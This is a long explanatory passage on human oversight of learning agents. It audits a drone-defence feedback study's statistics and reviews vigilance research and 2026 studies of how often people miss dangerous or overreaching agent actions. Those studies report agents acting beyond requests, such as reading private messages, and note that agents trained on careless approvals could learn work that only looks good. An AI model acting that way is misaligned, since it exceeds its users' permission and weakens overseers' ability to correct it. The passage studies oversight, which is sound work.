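Here Δ is the smallest change worth detecting, and s is the standard deviation of the changes, which the researcher can estimate from a pilot. The value of z₁ depends on the significance threshold (1.96 for the usual 5%), and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a change of size Δ. If s is 20 points and Δ is 10, the study needs this many people:

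| Tests planned | Strictest Holm threshold | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 34 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 41 |
| 4 | 0.0125 | 48 |
| 6 | 0.0083 | 52 |

Choosing two scales in advance instead of testing all six reduces the number of people needed by 11. The formula assumes a test of the average change, and a signed-rank test needs about 5% more people if the changes follow a bell curve. Showing each person only one interface requires many more people. If individual ratings also have a standard deviation of 20 points, a single unpaired test needs 64 people in each group.

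These numbers refer to people who finish. If one in five leaves early, 41 finishers require 52 recruits.

### Software for online studies

Recruiting 50 people is easier if they can take part from home. Taylor and colleagues built HIPPO Gym, an open-source platform that lets people teach an agent through a web browser. A website shows the task and collects the person's input, and a server connects the website to the agent. Optional scripts run the study on Amazon's cloud service. The platform works with OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of test tasks that includes Atari games and simulated robots. It supports demonstrations, ratings and mouse clicks that point out mistakes, and people can also change the speed of the task. In a workload study it is better to fix the speed, or at least record it, because it affects temporal demand.

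Taylor and colleagues urge researchers to recruit people from outside AI laboratories. They cite a study in which people without a robotics background taught a robot significantly differently from roboticists, which affected how well some algorithms worked. They also found a correlation between gaming experience and remote control of a drone. Ratings from computing students may therefore not apply to a system that warehouse staff will operate.

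### Five drones and an airport

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning*, Islam, Das and colleagues measured how well agents learned from people and how demanding the people found helping them. They built a simulator in which five drones protect an airport's restricted zone from one intruding drone. The intruder starts about a kilometre away and flies at up to 10 metres per second, and a defending drone stops it by getting within 10 metres. The ground radar has a 5% chance of missing the intruder each second.

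Each defending drone observes its distance from the intruder and from the zone over the last three time steps, but not where the other defenders are. At every step, it turns one way or the other. The drones receive a reward of 1 for stopping the intruder and −1 if the intruder reaches the zone, plus a small reward for getting closer to the intruder.

The operator sees a map with the drones, their detection ranges, the radar and the intruder, if the system has detected it. The operator right-clicks to select a drone and left-clicks to give it a waypoint. The operator can also queue several waypoints, delete them, zoom in, pause the simulation, or run it at one, two or five times normal speed.

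Each drone has a ranked list of controllers, and a command from a higher-ranked controller overrides those from lower ones. When the operator places a waypoint, the drone stops following its learned policy and takes the shortest path there. It returns to the policy when it has no waypoints left. Operators therefore don't have to remember to return control, although a drone may resume its policy before they expect it to. The system runs on Cogment, another open-source platform, which can connect several agents and people to one simulation.

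Islam and colleagues collected 500 winning episodes from each of three sources: a trained agent flying alone, people controlling all five drones, and people correcting trained drones. They then trained new agents, drawing 30% of each batch from these recordings and 70% from each agent's own experience. The training included the margin loss for demonstrations. The group had left this loss out of an earlier workshop paper, *Human-AI interactions in real-world complex environments using a comprehensive reinforcement learning framework* (2023), because it hadn't improved learning in initial tests.

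Agents that learned from corrections won more than 80% of their test episodes within 1,000 episodes of training. Agents without help took 5,000 or more, though elsewhere the paper gives a figure of 3,500 for reaching 80%. Corrections also worked better than demonstrations by either people or the trained agent. The two kinds of demonstration worked about equally well (p = 0.57).

The likely reason is that the recordings with corrections were more varied. They covered 2,761 more distinct positions than the human demonstrations and 4,116 more than the trained agent's recordings. A person who corrects a competent agent probably adds manoeuvres that the agent wouldn't have tried, and the agent supplies the rest.

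The p-values for these learning results are too small, however. The researchers trained each type of agent five times, so a comparison of runs would have 25 pairs and U could not exceed 25, but the published values for this scenario go up to 197.5. The effect sizes printed beside them fit 441 pairs, or 21 × 21, so the researchers seem to have treated 21 points along each learning curve as independent. With five runs on each side, the smallest possible p-value is 0.008, even if every run of one type beats every run of the other. The advantage of corrections over no help would probably remain significant in a proper test, but the smaller advantage of human demonstrations might not.

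The figure of 1,000 episodes also excludes the training of the agent that people corrected, which a builder starting from nothing would have to do too. Still, recordings with corrections helped more than recordings of a trained agent flying alone, so the people did contribute something.

### Auditing the workload claim

The same people rated their workload after each of two rounds. In the first, they controlled all five drones for 30 to 40 episodes, which took about 30 to 40 minutes, and then answered the NASA-TLX questions on sliders from 1 to 21. In the second, they corrected trained drones for about as long and answered the same questions. Islam and colleagues conclude that correcting the drones involves less mental demand, temporal demand and effort than controlling them.

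A reader can check the effect sizes from the published values of U. For mental demand, U is 113 and there are 11 ratings in each condition, so

r = 2 × 113 / 121 − 1 = 0.87

The other five also match the paper's. The table adds the threshold from Holm's correction.

| Scale | p-value | Effect size | Holm threshold | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 0.0006 | 0.87 | 0.0083 | Yes |
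| Frustration | 0.0014 | 0.81 | 0.0100 | Yes |
| Effort | 0.0026 | 0.76 | 0.0125 | Yes |
| Performance | 0.0098 | 0.65 | 0.0167 | Yes |
| Temporal demand | 0.0430 | 0.51 | 0.0250 | No |
| Physical demand | 0.5711 | 0.15 | – | No |

Mental demand passes easily, but temporal demand fails, even though the abstract mentions the two together. Participants could also pause the simulation or choose its speed, and the paper doesn't report what they chose. A participant who got bored because the drones were performing well might have run round two at five times the speed. The two ratings of time pressure would then describe different tasks.

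The biggest problem is that the drones in the correction round were already competent. The trained agent that recorded the 500 solo episodes won about 85% of the time. If the corrected drones were similar, people could have watched most episodes without intervening, and the paper doesn't report how often they intervened. The study therefore compares doing all the work with overseeing a competent team. Early in training, when an agent needs constant correction, corrections might be as demanding as demonstrations.

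Demonstrations also always came first, so by round two people knew the controls and the intruder's habits better. In a harder scenario, the win rate of drones following a fixed rule fell from 60% to 53%, while people's rose from 62% to 64%. Islam and colleagues take this as a sign that people had improved with practice. Practice would have lowered the workload ratings in round two and tiredness would have raised them, and the design can't separate the two effects.

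The wording of the questions may have produced part of the difference. Participants had to say how demanding the task was "compared to the previous round", although round one had no previous round. Suppose someone finds both rounds equally demanding and marks 15 out of 21 after the first. After the second, the literal answer is "about the same", and most people would mark that at 11, the middle of the slider. The rating would drop by four points although the workload hadn't changed.

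Perhaps most participants ignored the wording. Clicking on a map takes little physical effort, so literal answers should have raised the physical demand ratings towards the middle in round two, and these ratings didn't change significantly. But nobody can tell from the published results how each person read the questions. (The appendix also promises six questions and prints only five, without frustration.)

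Thirty people agreed to take part and only 11 finished. The paper doesn't say when or why the others left. If some gave up during round two because they found it tedious or confusing, their ratings are missing from exactly the condition that came out better. Some participants came from the project's partner organisations and may have known which result the researchers hoped for. (The ages in the paper, which average 26 with a standard deviation of 6.4 and a range of 18 to 50, can't describe these 11 people. A single 50-year-old among them would push the standard deviation above 7.5.)

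The amount of practice is uncertain too. To collect 500 winning demonstrations at a 64% win rate, 11 people would have to fly about 70 episodes each, roughly twice the planned number.

Finally, the Mann-Whitney test is meant for unpaired data, but the same people gave both sets of ratings. Using an unpaired test on paired ratings usually hides real differences, as in the example with six people, so a paired test might have given stronger results. That would only happen if people who gave high ratings in round one also tended to give high ratings in round two, and the wording of the questions makes this doubtful.

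The published figures do limit how far the paired result could differ. Of the 121 comparisons for mental demand, only 8 go against corrections, counting each tie as half. If k people did not give corrections a lower rating, each of them accounts for at least half a comparison against corrections, and each pair of them for at least one more, which adds up to at least k²/2. Since the total is 8, k can't be more than 4, so at least seven of the 11 people rated corrections as less mentally demanding. For temporal demand, the same calculation shows only that at least four people rated corrections as less demanding.

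The study doesn't test the interface, because people used the same map and waypoints in both rounds. Testing it would have been useful, because Doroftei and colleagues, writing about systems that detect and counter drones, note that standard evaluation frameworks treat the operator's interface as decisive for workload and for how quickly people assess a threat.

Most of the people who finished found overseeing five trained drones less mentally demanding, and probably less frustrating, than controlling five drones themselves. This gives builders a reason to train an agent somewhat before asking people to correct it. It isn't good evidence that corrections are easier to give than demonstrations, or that they reduce time pressure. By contrast, the test of learned alerts with the Spot robot randomised the order of its missions, so practice can't easily explain its result.

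These figures come from the December 2023 preprint. A journal version appeared in *Neural Computing and Applications* in 2025, according to dblp, an index of computer science publications. Anyone citing the workload result should check whether that version uses a paired test and corrects for comparing six scales.

### A better version of the study

A new study could separate the kind of help from the skill of the agent by having everyone do three things:

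- control all five drones,
- correct drones that are early in training and lose most of their episodes, and
- correct drones that are fully trained.

Comparing the first two conditions would show whether corrections are easier even when the agent needs a lot of them. Comparing the last two would show how much easier the job gets as the agent improves. Making both comparisons on the two chosen scales, mental and temporal demand, takes four tests. These require 48 people if the changes vary as much as in the earlier example, or about 51 with a signed-rank test. Three conditions can come in six orders, so 54 people would allow nine per order. If participants dropped out at the same rate as in the airport study, the researchers would have to recruit 148 people, so it would be worth paying them to finish and keeping the session short. At about a minute per episode, 20 episodes per condition would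 take an hour, plus practice.

The simulation should run at one fixed speed without pauses, and the drones shouldn't learn during the session. Each condition should use a comparable set of starting positions. Participants should answer the original NASA-TLX questions after each condition, with no mention of earlier rounds. The software should count waypoints and takeovers, so that readers can tell whether participants did a little work or none. If a participant leaves, the researchers should record when and why, and assign a replacement to the same order of conditions.

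Researchers can then train new agents on the recordings. To find out which kind of help makes the best use of people's time, they should give each agent recordings from the same number of human minutes, including minutes spent on failed attempts.

Testing the interface requires a separate experiment in which every participant corrects the same trained drones with two different screens. One could be the existing map, and the other could suggest a waypoint for the drone best placed to intercept the intruder. With two scales and two orders, 44 people would be enough for a signed-rank test. Either experiment would cover only about an hour of work. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (2026), a review, notes that studies of how people interact with AI are often limited to short, single sessions.

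### A checklist for readers

- Did anything differ between the conditions besides the thing the researchers wanted to test, such as the agent's skill or the pace?
- Did the order of conditions vary?
- Did participants answer the original questions, straight after each condition?
- How many people started, how many finished, and when did the others leave?
- Does the test match the design? With n independent results in each condition, U can't be larger than n².
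- Does the result pass a correction for every scale the researchers tested?
- Does the paper give raw scores for each scale, and is it clear which end of the performance scale is good?
- If the paper recommends an interface, did anyone compare it with another one?

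## Keeping human help reliable over hours and months

Most experiments on human help are short. Each mission in the Spot study took ten minutes, and the people who rated a crate-sorting robot worked for at most 15 minutes. A real operator may do such a job for whole shifts, for months. A half-hour study can easily miss how attention fades, which can happen within the first hour, and how the job changes as the agent improves over time.

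### Watching for something that rarely happens

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth tried to work out the best shift length for airborne radar operators. Shalev describes Mackworth's test in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A pointer moved one step around a blank dial each second and occasionally skipped a step. Participants had to report the skips, which came 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every 100 movements. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

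After the first 30 minutes, people missed far more skips, and they did not improve for the rest of the session. Those who took the break recovered completely. Detecting the decline required testing people for more than half an hour, and finding when it began required scoring shorter periods within the two hours separately.

Some participants were also waiting for a phone call, which came after an hour and urged them to try harder. Their detection rate then rose sharply. The interruption probably mattered more than the message, since *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, reports that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Feedback on performance did help. The review also describes a later experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced both missed signals and the slowing of reactions.

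An operator may catch fewer failures for several reasons, and each calls for a different remedy. Signal detection theory separates a person's readiness to raise the alarm from their sensitivity, d′, which is how well they can tell a failure from normal behavior:

d′ = z(share of failures caught) − z(share of normal events that raise an alarm)

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is 0.84. In an invented example, an operator catches 80% of failures at the start of a shift and 60% later.

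| | Failures caught | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the shift | 80% | 10% | 2.1 |
| Later, if the operator is more reluctant to raise the alarm | 60% | 3% | 2.1 |
| Later, if the operator is worse at recognizing failures | 60% | 10% | 1.5 |
| Later, if the operator looks away a quarter of the time | 60% | 7.5% | 1.7 |

An operator who is reluctant to flag a problem may need an easier way to do it, such as a pause button that doesn't end the episode. One who no longer recognizes failures may need a slower pace, and one who looks away needs a break or an alert. Builders can't tell these cases apart if they log only the failures that operators catch.

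Researchers still disagree about which explanation is most common. Klein and Feltmate describe an early view that people become reluctant when events are slow and lose sensitivity when events come fast. Recent work has questioned the loss of sensitivity, partly because many of the studies recorded so few false alarms. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, another review, cites researchers who attribute much of the decline to motivation and effort. The decline isn't universal, since detections didn't fall at all in a 1963 experiment by Broadbent and Gregory.

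Watching can feel like hard work even when little happens, as participants in the ThriftyDAgger study found when they had to watch three robots. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* describes one family of theories in which sustained attention is itself stressful and demanding. Other researchers blame monotony, which lets the mind wander.

### What the operator loses as the agent improves

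Suppose an operator supervises 400 actions a day, and 5% of them, or 20, need correcting. If the agent improves until only 0.05% need correcting, the operator makes one correction in a five-day week. That correction is also likely to be hard, because the agent has learned to handle the easy cases.

Rarity itself also makes failures harder to catch. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which people looked for a slightly larger disk in a row of six. The larger disk appeared in 2% to 36% of the rows, and people detected a smaller share of the larger disks when they were rare. An operator whose agent fails once a week may therefore be more likely to miss a failure than one whose agent fails 20 times a day.

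Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) described the general problem. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves a person to monitor the system and step in when it fails. But stepping in takes skill and an understanding of the current situation, and people get both from doing the routine work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this argument to AI agents. As an agent gets better, the person becomes less prepared for the few cases where help matters most.

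There is good evidence that more skilled people fix more of an agent's mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people work with a coding agent on six programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't detect. Beginners fixed 17% of these defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57% (p = 0.041).

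The evidence that people lose skill by using agents is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on skill loss among people who use AI, and an experiment in which people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker connectivity between brain regions. That doesn't show they would be bad at taking over a robot. One person told Dissanayake's group that their own coding skills were "getting rusty", but in the group's experiment, people who often delegated to agents were no worse at fixing defects. This is only weak evidence against Bainbridge, because good programmers may delegate more. A direct test would follow the same operators for months and compare their takeovers at the start and the end.

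### How often people catch an agent's mistakes

Many software agents ask for permission before they act. This is similar to evaluative feedback, except that the person judges an action before it happens. Several 2026 studies measured how often people approve or overlook something they shouldn't.

In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and partway through each session one routine request changed into a clearly dangerous command. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the person had asked for, such as reading private messages. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compared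 an ordinary approval prompt with screens that gave more information, including one designed to make the consequences clear.

| Study | What people should have stopped | Share they let through |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A dangerous command among routine requests | 86% |
| Yan | Actions beyond the request, when the assistant asked first | 40% to 67%, depending on the permission system |
| *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* | Unsafe requests | 55% with an ordinary prompt, 24% with the consequences screen |
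| Dissanayake and colleagues | Silent defects in finished code | 61% |

Fatigue explains only part of this. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, so even fresh testers missed about five out of six. Yan's participants took only about 11 minutes for the whole study. Many people evidently don't check carefully even at the start, which a rest break won't fix.

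The testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose. Those who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the comparison because it used the results to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Some of Yan's participants may simply have liked what the assistant offered. Nearly all the participants let it call the airport to confirm a flight, which they hadn't asked it to do.

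In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so even a careful person would approve them. Users reject plans far more often, turning down 39% of those the agent presents for approval. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. Repeated approval is therefore weak evidence that someone trusts the agent.

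### Whether agents wear down the people who oversee them

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current AI agents damage the abilities that oversight depends on. An agent produces plans, explanations and actions faster than a person can review them. The person starts to rely on shortcuts, gets less practice at judging the work, and then relies on the shortcuts even more. As an example, they cite Dhanorkar and Passi's *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an interview study of 17 experienced developers. Some took an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, or assumed that code that passed its tests was correct.

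The last step of the argument matters most for a learning agent. If developers train the agent on people's approvals, it can learn from careless ones to produce work that looks good at a glance. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possibility, and most of their evidence comes from other kinds of automation or from short studies. The developers Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed also described a more active kind of oversight, in which they set limits in advance and planned work with the agent, as well as monitoring it and reviewing the results.

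The best reply to Mitchell and colleagues is that agents should ask less often and choose their requests better. Suppose 10 of an agent's 200 daily actions are dangerous. If the agent asks about all 200, a tired operator might catch half of the dangerous ones, or 5. If it asks only about the 40 most suspicious actions, which include 9 of the dangerous ones, an alert operator might catch 80% of those, or about 7. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) also argues that when reviewers tire, the safest policy is to ask about only some actions. But somebody has to decide which actions are risky, and the reviewers in that study agreed only moderately when they labelled 125 actions.

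Yan's experiment shows that reducing the number of requests isn't enough to keep human help reliable. Some participants approved or denied every action, while others set standing rules in advance to always allow, always ask about or never allow an action. The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but people with rules blocked only 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with 60% for people who judged each one. Those with rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then mostly approved the assistant's requests.

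Giving people better information seems more promising. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, people approved 55% of unsafe requests with an ordinary prompt, 32.5% with a plain chronological log, and 24% with a screen designed around consequences, though the difference between the log and the consequences screen could be due to chance. People also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests with the consequences screen than with the ordinary prompt (86% against 92%).

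Mitchell and colleagues recommend limiting what needs approval and grouping related actions for review, but Bainbridge's argument suggests that this isn't enough. The learned alerts in the Spot study reduced both requests and workload, but fewer requests also give the operator less practice.

### Three months in the job

People also have to want to do the work well. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops with 12 people who had experience grading in computer science or psychology. Each participant had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by regrading every answer themselves, which they found inefficient and frustrating. They felt better about checking selected cases, such as students who would narrowly fail.

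The groups then designed interfaces on paper. Two groups left out the accept/reject choice for each test because it encouraged people to regrade everything. The designs also included confidence scores, reminders to take a break, and a page for sharing odd answers with colleagues. One group wanted a chatbot with a human-like name and appearance, though Faas and colleagues warn that this could bias the person's judgement. Faas and colleagues turned the ideas into 12 design considerations, such as variety, feedback, control over the work and contact with other people. The workshops didn't test whether any of these helped people find more errors.

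Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) later tried some of them in a real job, following eight university tutors for three months in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*. An AI learning assistant helped 159 students with statistics exercises, and each tutor reviewed at least five of its conversations a week and wrote feedback on its behavior. The researchers attended weekly meetings, held workshops after 6 and 12 weeks, and gave out four questionnaires.

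The tutors found the workload manageable, but the work was unsatisfying because it was repetitive, they couldn't see whether their feedback changed anything, and they had no contact with the students. One said it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". A questionnaire about mental and temporal demand could easily miss these problems. In week 9, the researchers introduced six changes.

| Change | How it worked out |
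|---|---|
| A filter for choosing which conversations to review | Tutors valued the control, and the work became more varied |
| A page for sharing conversations with other tutors | It created a sense of community |
| Comments on the tutors' own feedback | Tutors valued them but wanted them sooner and more often |
| One update to the assistant, based on the tutors' feedback | The purpose became clearer, but tutors still doubted that their work had a lasting effect |
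| A way to save conversations for later | Tutors said little about it, though one used it to discuss cases with colleagues |
| One-way messages to students | Tutors could address specific problems, but felt little more connected to students |

After the changes, seven of the eight tutors rated their sense of mastery higher. All but one rated the work as equally or less sociable, even though they praised the sharing page. Faas and colleagues suspect that the page made the tutors notice how little contact they had. The tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks, at the end of a busy semester. They also received all six changes at once, so the ratings can't show which change affected them.

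An interface can show tutors where they disagree, but whoever runs the system has to decide how the assistant should behave. One tutor noticed making opposite judgements about similar problems in different conversations. With a learning agent, contradictory standards go directly into the training data.

### Shifts, test cases and drills

Researchers have tested some ways of keeping operators attentive and only proposed others.

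| Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Regular breaks | Mackworth and later researchers found clear benefits, mostly with simple signals |
| Feedback on missed cases | It reduced the decline in Mackworth's work |
| Planted test cases | Anthropic used them to measure attention, not to maintain it |
| Rotation between tasks | Mitchell and colleagues recommend it but didn't test it |
| Regular practice without the agent | Mitchell and colleagues recommend it but didn't test it |
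| Checking logs for automatic approval | Dissanayake and colleagues found some useful signs in one experiment |

For continuous watching, 30-minute shifts are a sensible first guess. The right length depends on the task, since a robot dropping a cup is easier to notice than a pointer skipping a step. To find it, a builder can run a pilot for several hours and plot the share of failures caught in each half-hour.

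Most of an agent's real failures may go unnoticed, so the builder also needs failures whose timing is known. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting errors in the agent's output and giving people who miss them a break, a different task or more training. Showing that an operator is reliable takes many planted errors. An operator who catches all n of them could still have a true miss rate as high as about 3/n. This upper limit is 10% after 30 catches in a row, which would take six weeks at one planted error per working day.

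With a learning agent, the planted failures should come from recordings, and the system should keep the operator's responses to them out of the training data. Otherwise the agent learns from mistakes it didn't make. The failures also have to look like real ones, or operators will learn to recognize the tests. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could misuse such monitoring to judge staff, so it is better to tell operators in advance what the tests are for.

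Planted errors may also make people more attentive, but perhaps only briefly. In Dissanayake's experiment, people fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had involved a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between (p = 0.046). These numbers are small, and the fix rate showed no overall difference between defects before and after a visible failure. Telling people about their misses may help more. After participants learned halfway through the experiment how their solutions had done, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though some of that improvement may have come from practice.

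Rotation can give operators both rest and practice. An operator could spend part of the week doing the task by hand, or taking over in a simulator from saved situations where the agent failed. The builder can record how long each recovery takes and whether it succeeds, and compare the results with those from the operator's first month.

Between tests, the log can show whether approval is becoming automatic. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether review times fall while the approval rate stays the same, whether people spend no longer on complicated cases than on simple ones, and whether they stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Reviews could also get faster because the operator has become more skilled, which is another reason to use planted errors.

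Dissanayake and colleagues found that people spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. But people also spent a larger share of the time not typing when they fixed the defect (62% versus 43%), perhaps because they were reading and thinking. Heart and breathing measurements didn't distinguish the two outcomes, and eye movements didn't do so reliably.

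Asking people how confident they are is little use. Participants failed to fix 43 silent defects, and for 34 of those they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking how thoroughly they had checked worked better, as long as the researchers compared each person's ratings only with that person's other ratings. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on a five-point scale for the one they fixed. An operator could rate their own checking in a few seconds at the end of each session.
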